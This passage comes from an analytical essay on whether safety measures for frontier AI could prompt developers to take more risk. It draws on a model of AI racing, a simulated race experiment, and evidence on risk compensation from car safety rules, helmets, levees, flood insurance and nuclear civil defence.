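Developers may race because they want to beat their rivals, or because they ignore the danger they create for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two reasons. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Reaching that last stage sooner improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three companies, but each counts only its own loss.

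Racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. Removing the race but leaving the externality lowers the risk to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, and removing the race then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap.

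The order matters because the two forces multiply. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the three figures are 69, 20 and 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does.

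These results rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The large role of the contest therefore follows partly from this assumption.

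Gan also calculates that a 25 per cent improvement in the productivity of safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if no company sped up. But the companies raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent, an offset of about 0.26. For larger improvements the offset is between 0.29 and 0.34, so most of the benefit remains in every case.

More productive safety research can also make companies slow down. If safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan's starting assumption, the companies would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. Raising productivity from that level to the starting assumption makes them slow down, with an offset of about −0.8, because delay is worth more to a company when it learns more about safety in the meantime. A faster-rising threshold favours pacing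 in Fudenberg and Koh's model for much the same reason.

The research share and the risk both rise with the number of companies. With two companies, the research share is 11 per cent and the risk is 53 per cent; with four, they are 95 and 81 per cent. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all companies. If one of three adopts the coordinated pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

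### An experiment with a simulated race

Companies may not calculate as carefully as the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the part of two competing technology companies online, and analysed data from 338 participants.

In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 points each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

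Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which could wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always played safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent.

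Despite these odds, participants often chose unsafe development in every group. The researchers had predicted more safe choices when the danger was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference, so lowering the danger produced no detectable risk compensation. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Unsafe choices were more common in a 10 per cent group added later, but the difference was not statistically significant from the second round onwards.

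The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would switch to unsafe development. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect.

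The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After two safe moves, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of an unsafe choice, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The result was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded players' first-round choices. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

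Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people take more risks. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also lacked the shared danger that leads to mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

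## Evidence from drivers, athletes and patients

The players in the simulated race risked only points. Since the 1970s, researchers have also studied people who risked injury or death, mostly on the roads. Some found that protection did not change behaviour, and others found that people took enough extra risk to cancel out all the added safety. Much of the disagreement comes from the methods, but some comes from real differences between kinds of protection.

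### The car safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and stronger windscreens (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman wanted to know how many people would have died on the roads without these rules. He estimated how deaths before the rules had depended on alcohol, speed, income, the number of young drivers and a few other factors, then projected that pattern forward (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*).

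Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. The result Peltzman stated most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Drivers suffered a smaller share of the accidents and pedestrians a larger share, and accidents that damaged property became more common. If the rules would otherwise have saved lives, the offset was about 1.

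Peltzman's explanation was that a safer car makes speed and excitement less risky, so drivers choose more of both. His theory did not predict how much more. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about this explanation than about the death rate, and described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

The study is weak because its conclusion depends entirely on the projection. If some factor he left out was making the roads more dangerous in the late 1960s, the rules could have saved many lives without bringing deaths below the projected level. Crandall and Graham (1984), whose work Vrolix summarises, extended the data to 1981 and added several such factors, including car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They still found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside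 cars.

Comparing individual vehicles avoids the need to project a national trend. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile than cars that did not, after adjustment for vehicle type and age. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more. The comparison could still mislead if the people who drove regulated cars were more careful to begin with.

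### Seat belt laws and the people outside the car

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and every state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. A driver's belt also doesn't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if more of them die after a law takes effect, drivers may have become less careful.

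Several early studies found this pattern. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's seat-belt law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, but deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham found that American laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent, but that in states with the weaker kind of law, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists. These rises represent fewer deaths than the percentages might suggest, because about seven times as many people in the United States died inside cars as outside them.

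Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, suspected that some earlier researchers had confused cause and effect. People are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts change nobody's driving. Using figures for actual belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997, Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in use that the laws had caused. The laws raised use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they could only fine drivers they had stopped for something else.

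By their estimates, going from no seat belt use to universal use would prevent 5.2 occupant deaths per billion vehicle miles. It would also add 0.7 deaths among people outside cars, though that increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the 0.7 figure is right, the extra deaths would offset about 13 per cent of the lives saved, but the data are also consistent with an offset of 40 per cent.

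The study is therefore good evidence against a full offset but weaker evidence against a moderate one. A simple comparison between states gives 1.1 extra deaths outside cars, so the better method did not reduce the estimate by much. It also made the estimate less precise, which is partly why the effect was no longer statistically significant. A second version of the analysis, which measured proportional changes, instead found that deaths outside cars fell slightly as belt use rose.

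Counting deaths outside cars also misses crashes that hurt only the people inside. If belted drivers had more of these crashes, the laws would save fewer occupants than expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. But they traced the gap to the government's data on belt use, which came from drivers in fatal crashes instead of roadside counts. The gap may therefore reflect an inflated official estimate rather than riskier driving.

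One of their results remained unexplained. In the proportional version, the stricter laws were associated with about 9 per cent more deaths among people outside cars. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, and this effect was no longer significant. The stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main estimates showed no change in deaths outside cars. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with more people, three of four versions linked switching to the stricter laws with more deaths outside cars. Some compensation is still possible, but it must be small enough to appear in only some versions of the analysis.

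In experiments that measure driving directly, people do drive less cautiously when belted. Janssen (1994) had people drive 105 km on Dutch motorways, and those who did not normally wear a belt drove faster when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and following other cars more closely. In Streff and Geller's go-cart experiment, people who drove first without a belt and then with one sped up. Vrolix reports both results, which suggest that people respond when they notice a change in their own protection. They do not show that the response outweighs the benefit of the belt.

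### Anti-lock brakes in taxis and family cars

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with these brakes, which makes it hard to tell how much of any difference in safety is due to the brakes and how much to the drivers' caution. To address this, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior in 1985 and 1986.

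The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced others to swerve or brake. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. If the brakes would have prevented accidents had drivers not changed their behavior, the offset was about 1.

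Random assignment makes this the strongest single result in favour of a full offset. But accidents are rare, so a trial in one city cannot distinguish an offset of 1 from one of, say, 0.7. Taxi drivers also know their cars unusually well and can earn more by finishing a trip sooner. Norwegian taxi drivers behaved similarly in a study that Vrolix describes. Those with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

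Ordinary drivers may respond less. The US road safety agency NHTSA lent each participant one of six cars fitted with recording instruments for two months. The car had anti-lock brakes for one month and conventional brakes for the other. The agency found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking. One month may have been too short for drivers to learn what the brakes can do, and with so few cars the study could have missed a small effect.

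Accident statistics alone can appear to show compensation where there is none. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car in front but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. Their drivers may not have been any less careful, since a car that stops quickly is harder for the car behind to avoid. TRL, a British transport research body, found more accidents among older men and women in cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that many drivers could not benefit from the system even when they knew about it.

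### Racing, cycling and medicine

Racing drivers have more to gain from risk than taxi drivers do. Trammell says the evidence of a large risk-compensation effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, and cites Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). A slightly higher speed can greatly improve a racing driver's chance of winning, so racing drivers could benefit from taking much more risk than their fear of a crash allows. Someone driving to work gains a few minutes at most by speeding. Trammell gives no figure for the offset in racing.

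The results for bicycle helmets are mostly reassuring. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that found that helmets reduced injuries and found limited evidence of any harm. Individual studies of behaviour have mixed results. One found that helmets had no effect on speed, and another that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. In a third, cyclists who reported always wearing a helmet took risks more often. This is weak evidence of compensation, because cyclists who expect to take risks have more reason to buy a helmet.

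Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, avoided this problem by choosing what each participant wore. They gave some participants a helmet and others a baseball cap, and told them that the headgear was only there to hold an eye-tracking device. The helmet wearers scored significantly higher on laboratory tests of risk-taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests. If this effect also occurs outside the laboratory, merely being reminded of safety could make people bolder. But the participants were not cycling, and a higher test score does not show that they would be injured more often on the road.

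In medicine, people may take more risk because of somebody else's precaution. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, people came nearer to a partner who wore a mask, but the extra closeness "at best" partially offset the mask's benefit. Distance is only one of the things that affect infection, so the study could not measure every way people might have become less careful.

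Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection, raised a similar worry that users might feel protected and stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) argues that researchers should abandon the idea of risk compensation for PrEP, partly because they have confused it with disinhibition. A drunk person who takes a sexual risk because he no longer cares about it is disinhibited, whereas someone who goes without a condom because a pill has made infection less likely is compensating and may be making a sensible choice.

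If PrEP prevented nine in ten HIV infections, its users would need ten times as many risky encounters to cancel the benefit. But the medicine does not protect against syphilis or gonorrhoea, so these could spread even while HIV declined. A study that counted only HIV infections would find that riskier behaviour offset little of the benefit, and would miss the increase in other infections.

### Whether people restore a fixed level of risk

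The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk and behaves like a thermostat. Drivers speed up when a road feels safer than their target and slow down when it feels more dangerous, until the risk matches the target again. On this theory, safety measures can reduce accidents only until people adjust. To reduce accidents lastingly, society would have to change the target itself, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

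If Wilde's theory applied to AI, hardening would achieve nothing in the long run, and only changing what developers want would help. In Trammell's model, the theory corresponds to an offset of exactly 1 in every case, but the model gives that result only for one particular set of preferences.

Wilde's best-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year. Wilde argues that drivers felt in more danger and took extra care until they got used to the change. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but drivers could take extra care on an unfamiliar side of the road without aiming for a fixed level of risk.

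The results for seat belts are hard to reconcile with the theory. Evans and Graham found some compensation, but they rejected the theory because occupant deaths fell by about as much as engineers had predicted. In the longer series that Anderson and colleagues used, the benefit of stricter laws lasted at least four years. Other research is more mixed. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor wrote in *Risk homeostasis theory* that earlier studies of the theory had sometimes reached opposite results. They also noted that, before their own study, there was little empirical support for the version of the theory in which people cancel out a change in risk by adjusting their behaviour, switching to another means of transport, or avoiding the risk altogether.

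The theory is also difficult to test. Vrolix points out that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their target level of risk or how to measure it. If a safety measure fails, a supporter can say that people took more risks to return to their target, and if it succeeds, the supporter can say that the target must have changed. Risk compensation is the more modest claim that people give up some safety in some circumstances, and the evidence for it is much better.

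### The conditions for compensation

The circumstances were the subject of a lecture that Hedlund gave in 2000 to a conference on injury prevention. He proposed four conditions, and expected people not to compensate if any of them was missing:

- The person notices the measure.
- It affects the person, for instance by making a task easier or by making them feel safer.
- The person has a motive to take more risk.
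- The person is free to do so.

Brakes meet the first two conditions especially well, because a driver feels the difference every time the car stops hard, whereas a stronger windscreen makes no difference until something hits it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* uses the same examples to explain why better brakes encourage people to drive faster and shatterproof windscreens do not. This may be why several researchers have found more compensation for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that make them less harmful.

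Airbags are a possible exception. They work only in a crash, yet Peterson and colleagues found that injury claims rose after manufacturers fitted them, though only in two of the four yearly comparisons. Buyers may know about airbags from advertisements, so people may not need to feel a measure working to notice it. The helmet experiment is harder to reconcile with Hedlund's account, since participants took more risk without thinking of the helmet as protection.

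The table applies the four conditions to the main cases. The offset for seat belts counts only deaths outside cars, and the judgements about conditions are approximate.

| Measure | Estimated offset | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules | About 1 in Peltzman; above 0 but well below 1 in Crandall and Graham; no sign of one in Robertson | Motive and freedom; drivers would notice belts and brakes more than windscreens |
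| Seat belt laws | About 0.1, not distinguishable from 0, in Cohen and Einav | Noticed, with motive and freedom; little effect on the task of driving |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | About 1 in Aschenbrenner and Biehl | All four, with a strong motive |
| Anti-lock brakes in ordinary cars | No change in driving in NHTSA | Freedom; weaker motive, and an effect only in hard braking |
| Bicycle helmets | Small, if any, in the meta-analysis | Noticed, with freedom; motive varies between riders |
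| Face masks | Above 0 but below 1 | All four, with a modest motive |

The conditions explain the contrast between taxi drivers and seat belt wearers fairly well. They explain less about the disagreement over the 1960s rules, which is about method, since researchers reached different answers about the same measures.

### How an AI company compares

A company developing AI clearly meets two of the four conditions. It has a strong motive to take more risk, closer to a racing driver's than a commuter's, because a better model can win customers from its rivals. It also has a good deal of freedom, because it usually chooses its own release dates.

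The company is more likely to notice a large pledge than a change in DNA screening. The condition it meets least well is being affected by the measure. A taxi driver notices new brakes at the next junction, but a developer's daily work doesn't change when a hospital patches its computers. The developer might respond if it expected fewer lawsuits or a milder public reaction to an accident, but it would have to work that out from reports and would rarely get feedback as immediate as a driver gets from brakes.

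Seat belts also differ from resilience in a way that Hedlund's list does not cover. A seat belt protects the person who decides how fast to drive, whereas resilience protects the public from the developer's decisions. The closest equivalent on the roads would be a padded suit for pedestrians. Drivers would speed up in response only if they had been driving more slowly out of concern for pedestrians or fear of punishment for hitting one.

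The offset could be smaller for AI than for drivers, because a company that mostly endangers other people may have held back little in the first place. Any compensation could also be more harmful. A driver who trusts his brakes too much may be hurt in the crash, so he has a reason to be careful about relying on them. If a developer overestimates society's defences against cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on hospitals, power companies and their customers.

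AI takeover is the main exception, since the developer's own staff would be among the victims. Like drivers, they have a personal reason to be careful. Resilience protects them so little from takeover that it should not make them less careful about that risk.

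## Evidence from flood defences and climate policy

Flood defences resemble AI resilience more than seat belts do in one respect. A government builds them for a whole community, and property developers, home buyers and local officials then decide how much more to build behind them. These people rarely bear the whole loss if the defences fail, because taxpayers elsewhere pay for some of the rebuilding.

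### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the moderate floods that used to come every few years, so the land becomes more attractive and more people build on it. But engineers design each levee for a flood of a certain height. When a higher one comes, the water pours over the top and reaches what people have built since. Researchers call this increase in building the levee effect.

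Suppose 100 houses stand beside a river. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a moderate flood, which does $20,000 of damage to each house, and a 1 per cent chance of a severe flood, which does $100,000. Expected losses are $300,000 a year. A levee that stops only the moderate floods cuts this to $100,000. If the number of houses then doubles, expected losses rise to $200,000, so the offset is 0.5. The levee still saves $100,000 in an average year, but a severe flood now costs $20 million instead of $10 million. If the number of houses triples, the offset is 1 and a severe flood costs $30 million.

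The geographer Gilbert White worried about such responses while the US government was building flood defences on a large scale. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, White (1945) estimated that each year floods caused at least $75 million in property losses and about 83 deaths. He argued that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because people had moved closer to rivers, most of which had become no more dangerous. He also pointed out that an overtopped levee causes the greatest possible loss, whereas a reservoir still prevents some of the damage from a flood that exceeds its capacity.

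White was more cautious about whether protection raised average losses. On what he called "meager evidence", he thought reservoirs and deeper river channels might raise them by encouraging people to build on the floodplain, unless governments also controlled land use.

He also noticed that people who moved in later could be less prepared than those already there. Power stations, waterworks and railways often needed to be near a river, and their operators had become good at coping with floods. Their success attracted houses and shops whose owners lacked the same foresight and skill, and so depended more on public help.

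Some of the harm from levees is unrelated to new building. According to research described by UC Davis, the Sny Island levee prevents about $51 million in flood damage a year, mostly to farming. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the risk of damage is higher than it would be with no levee, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee can also raise floodwater in nearby Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. These effects would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour, so they are not part of the offset.

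House prices reflect both the protection levees provide and the harm they do to neighbours. Bradt and Aldy, in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, estimate that levees raise the value of homes behind them by 3 to 4 per cent and lower the value of nearby homes by 1 to 5 per cent.

### How much building levees attract

The levee effect seems to be real and fairly large. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas without levees. The effect lasted for decades, though it faded.

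In the example above, suppose the number of houses would have grown by 2 per cent a year without the levee and grows by 3 per cent with it. After 30 years there are 243 houses instead of 181. Expected losses are $243,000 a year, compared with $181,000 if the levee had attracted no extra building and $543,000 with no levee. The extra building therefore cancels only 17 per cent of the levee's protection, an offset of 0.17, rather than half. A severe flood, however, would cost a third more than without the extra houses.

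In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues compared urban growth before and after the construction of thousands of American levees. Growth sped up by 62 per cent on the protected floodplains and by 29 per cent in the surrounding counties. The gap between these figures is a better guide to the levees' effect than the 62 per cent alone, but it could still be misleading if governments tended to build levees where they expected towns to grow.

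The response also varied by place. Some levees protected farmland that stayed farmland, and others protected towns that had already filled the floodplain. Those towns, like the developer at the ceiling in Trammell's model, had no room to respond to more protection. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* acknowledges that urban growth is not the same as flood risk. A raised house and a house with a basement add equally to the built-up area but would suffer very different damage in a flood.

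Other evidence is more mixed. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) follows American neighbourhoods for several decades after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which led to the country's largest expansion of levees. House prices rose in protected areas relative to unprotected ones, but it is unclear whether protection brought more people, because population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others.

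Ouazad and Kahn also simulated a levee that a government builds once and then lets decay. People kept moving in, and the neighbourhood continued to change for more than five decades, although the levee no longer protected them. The early gains eventually turned into losses. If companies came to rely on AI systems because society had good defences, they might similarly find it hard to stop when those defences became outdated.

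People may also build in dangerous places for reasons unrelated to protection. Lin, McDermott and Michaels studied the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where builders had historically avoided land prone to flooding and rising seas. Between 1990 and 2010, they built about as much on this land as in safer places, and in densely built coastal areas they built more. Lin and colleagues doubt that moral hazard or ignorance alone can explain this, and suggest that people accept the danger to live near a city. Much of the development behind levees might also have happened without them.

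### New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina

The best-known example of the levee effect is New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. Burby (2006) argued in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* that the federal government had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make dangerous areas safer. He called this the safe development paradox.

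The government counted on new building when it justified the levee project in New Orleans. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes Burby's finding that 79 per cent of the benefits needed to justify the project were to come from new development that the levees would make possible, and only 21 per cent from protecting existing development. Houses then replaced wetlands on a large scale, with the help of federal flood insurance.

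The 79 per cent is a share of the expected benefits, not an offset. But it shows that those planning protection may want the behavioural response. An AI resilience programme could raise the same problem if its supporters justified it mainly by the faster deployment it would allow.

Burby also blamed local officials, who he said give too little attention to policies that would make residents less vulnerable, even though residents suffer most in a disaster. He called this the local government paradox. He still thought comprehensive local planning could reduce disaster losses.

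*Hurricane Katrina and the Perversity Thesis*, a post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, urges caution about claims that protective programmes harm the people they are supposed to help, because such claims often sound plausible but rest on speculation about cause and effect. The objection is fair when the evidence is New Orleans alone, because nobody can observe how the city would have grown without its levees. It is weaker against the national studies of levees, which compare many places.

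### Insurance and disaster aid

Subsidised insurance and disaster aid can add moral hazard to the levee effect. Suppose a riverside house has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A buyer who values the location at an extra $1,500 a year would stay away if insurance cost $2,000. If the government subsidised the premium down to $1,200, the buyer would move in and gain $300 a year, but taxpayers would pay the other $800, so society would lose $500 a year overall.

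Disaster aid has a stronger effect in principle, because the people who receive it pay no premium. White thought public relief encouraged people to move onto floodplains for this reason. He expected insurance to discourage them if premiums reflected the danger to each property. But he foresaw that some people would prefer to rely on relief and others would stop paying premiums after a few dry years.

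A government may find it hard to withhold help even if it would prefer nobody to live on the floodplain. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in a 1977 passage that Ouazad and Kahn quote. The government has no reason to build a levee if the floodplain is empty, but once people have built houses there, protecting them is worth the cost. People can foresee this, so they build expecting a levee to follow. A law against building houses there would deter them, but a promise not to build a levee would do so only if they believed it.

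Ouazad and Kahn's simulations suggest that a government that could commit to a long-term plan would build levees and let them gradually decay. A government that could not commit would build a much larger system, and three to four times as many people would move onto the floodplain. These figures come from a model rather than a comparison of real governments.

Something similar could happen with AI if hospitals or power companies adopted systems that society would have considered too dangerous to approve in advance. The government might then have to pay for defences because withdrawing the systems would be too disruptive. The expectation that banks will be rescued creates a related problem.

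### Whether building rules limited the response

In the 1940s, White complained that Congress paid for flood protection without requiring any control over new building on floodplains. Congress changed course in 1968, when it created the National Flood Insurance Program, partly because it thought local rules allowed too much building in dangerous areas. As Ostriker and Russo (2022) explain in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, the programme maps high-risk areas, where the lowest floor of any new house must be above the predicted flood level. Owners there pay higher premiums, and those with federally backed mortgages must buy insurance. Enforcement of that requirement is loose, and only about half of homeowners in these areas have a policy.

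Ostriker and Russo tested the rules in Florida using the earliest available flood maps for parts of eleven counties. The original maps were crude, so land just inside a high-risk zone was probably about as dangerous as land just outside it. Decades later, there was 9 per cent less development just inside the zone than just outside it. The rules also raised the share of new houses built above the flood level by 27 percentage points.

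The researchers then used a model of the housing market to estimate that the rules had cut expected flood damage by 60 per cent. Three quarters of the reduction came from raising houses and one quarter from building in safer places. This is good evidence that conditions on building can limit losses, even when many people still choose to live in flood-prone areas. But insurance was available on both sides of the line, so the comparison does not show how much building the insurance itself encouraged.

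The rules were also badly targeted. Ostriker and Russo estimate that they achieved at most about a tenth of the possible benefit to society, because the same requirements applied throughout each zone and were too strict in the safer parts and too weak in the most dangerous ones. A charge based on each property's flood risk would have done much better.

A sharp boundary can also encourage people to build just beyond it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes research on more than 2,300 counties that found 24 per cent of development within 250 metres of a high-risk flood zone. Building just outside the zone is cheaper because the rules do not apply there. The figure alone does not show that the rules caused the clustering, since many towns grew up beside rivers long before the rules existed. A rule that restricted only AI models above a certain size might similarly lead developers to make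 models just small enough to avoid it.

US developers have built less on floodplains than many people assume. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that they have built 844,000 homes there since about 2000, fewer than if they had chosen sites at random. According to Planetizen's *Floodplain Development Largely Concentrated in Gulf Coast States* (2024), more than three quarters of the jurisdictions studied built less on floodplains than random siting would predict, and separate research found that ordinary zoning and building permits were among the most effective limits. But random siting is a weak standard, and developers could avoid floodplains overall while still building more wherever there was a new levee.

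Changes in the levee effect over time provide better evidence. Ding and colleagues found that the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to regulation. The timing fits, because the national programme reached most communities in the late 1970s and 1980s. Other factors, such as a shortage of attractive undeveloped sites, may also have contributed. Still, together with the results from Florida, the reversal suggests that a society can keep much of the benefit of protection if it also limits what people build in protected areas.

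### Protection and support for preventing climate change

Limits on building reduce the damage a flood can do, but they don't make floods less frequent. In climate policy, the worry is that protection will weaken efforts to prevent the danger itself. Governments can prevent warming by cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or limit the damage by adapting, for example by building sea walls. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air. If voters expect adaptation, solar geoengineering or carbon removal to work, they may support smaller cuts in emissions.

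Voters who accept more warming because a sea wall protects their own city are engaging in risk compensation, though people often call it moral hazard. The term "moral hazard" fits better when voters emit more today and leave the next generation to pay for removing the carbon.

Cutting emissions by less can be reasonable if carbon removal makes up the difference. Suppose a country plans to reduce its emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 60 million. It is then told that carbon removal will take 20 million tonnes a year out of the air, so it cuts emissions only to 80 million. If the removal happens, net emissions are 60 million tonnes, as planned, and the country may have saved money. But if only 5 million tonnes are removed, net emissions are 75 million, which is 15 million more than if removal had never been offered.

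News of a backup option could also increase support for cutting emissions. A voter who learns that scientists are considering reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might decide that warming is more serious than she had thought. Surveys can measure such changes of opinion, but emissions depend on the laws governments pass and the power stations companies build.

The US government spent heavily on levees after 1936 and still introduced building rules in 1968, so protection did not permanently prevent regulation. The levees may have delayed the rules, but the history of one country is not enough to tell.

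Governments can also justify flood rules more easily than emission cuts. A town that restricts building on its floodplain gets much of the benefit itself, whereas most of the benefit from one country's emission cuts goes to people elsewhere. Restrictions on AI developers fall between the two. They would protect a country's own hospitals and power grids, but much of the benefit could go to people abroad, who have no vote on whether the country relaxes its rules once its defences improve.

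## Whether civil defence and missile defence made nuclear war more thinkable

Critics of civil defence and missile defence feared that protection would make leaders readier to risk war and the public less afraid of it. They also feared an arms build-up, because a nuclear power, unlike a river held back by a levee, can respond to its rival's defences by building more missiles.

Governments have tried to protect people from nuclear attack through civil defence, which shelters or evacuates them, and missile defence, which shoots missiles down before they land. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) now online at Atomic Archive, summarises the dispute over civil defence. Some observers thought civil defence helped prevent war, because a country that could protect its people could threaten retaliation more believably. Others thought a vigorous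 programme would make nuclear war seem "survivable" instead of "unthinkable", and so more likely.

### Kahn's case for civil defence

In the 1950s many people believed that an all-out nuclear war would annihilate both sides. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) that such a war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but a limited one. If he was right, shelters and planning could save a large part of the population.

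In an article from the lectures that also led to his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn distinguished between deterring a direct attack on the United States and deterring an extreme provocation, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. America could deter a direct attack by ensuring it could retaliate. To deter an invasion of Western Europe, it had to threaten to start a nuclear war itself, and Soviet leaders would not believe that threat if America could not bear their retaliation. Kahn compared the situation to a non-aggression treaty with almost 200 million American hostages.

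Civil defence could help make an American threat to start a war believable. Together with stronger forces, it would give the United States "a credible capability for initiating a war" if the Soviet Union humiliated it in another crisis over Berlin.

Kahn therefore wanted protection to make leaders more willing to fight, much as the planners of the New Orleans levees wanted people to build behind them. He hoped this would give Soviet leaders a reason to negotiate. He also wanted the ability to survive a war in case one started by accident, and this benefit does not depend on anyone becoming bolder.

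Other supporters of civil defence made similar arguments. The CIA's *(Sanitized) Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* lists among their assumptions that a government unable to protect its population will hesitate to act. Critics accepted much the same assumption, and the two sides mainly disagreed about whether leaders emboldened by civil defence would prevent wars or start them.

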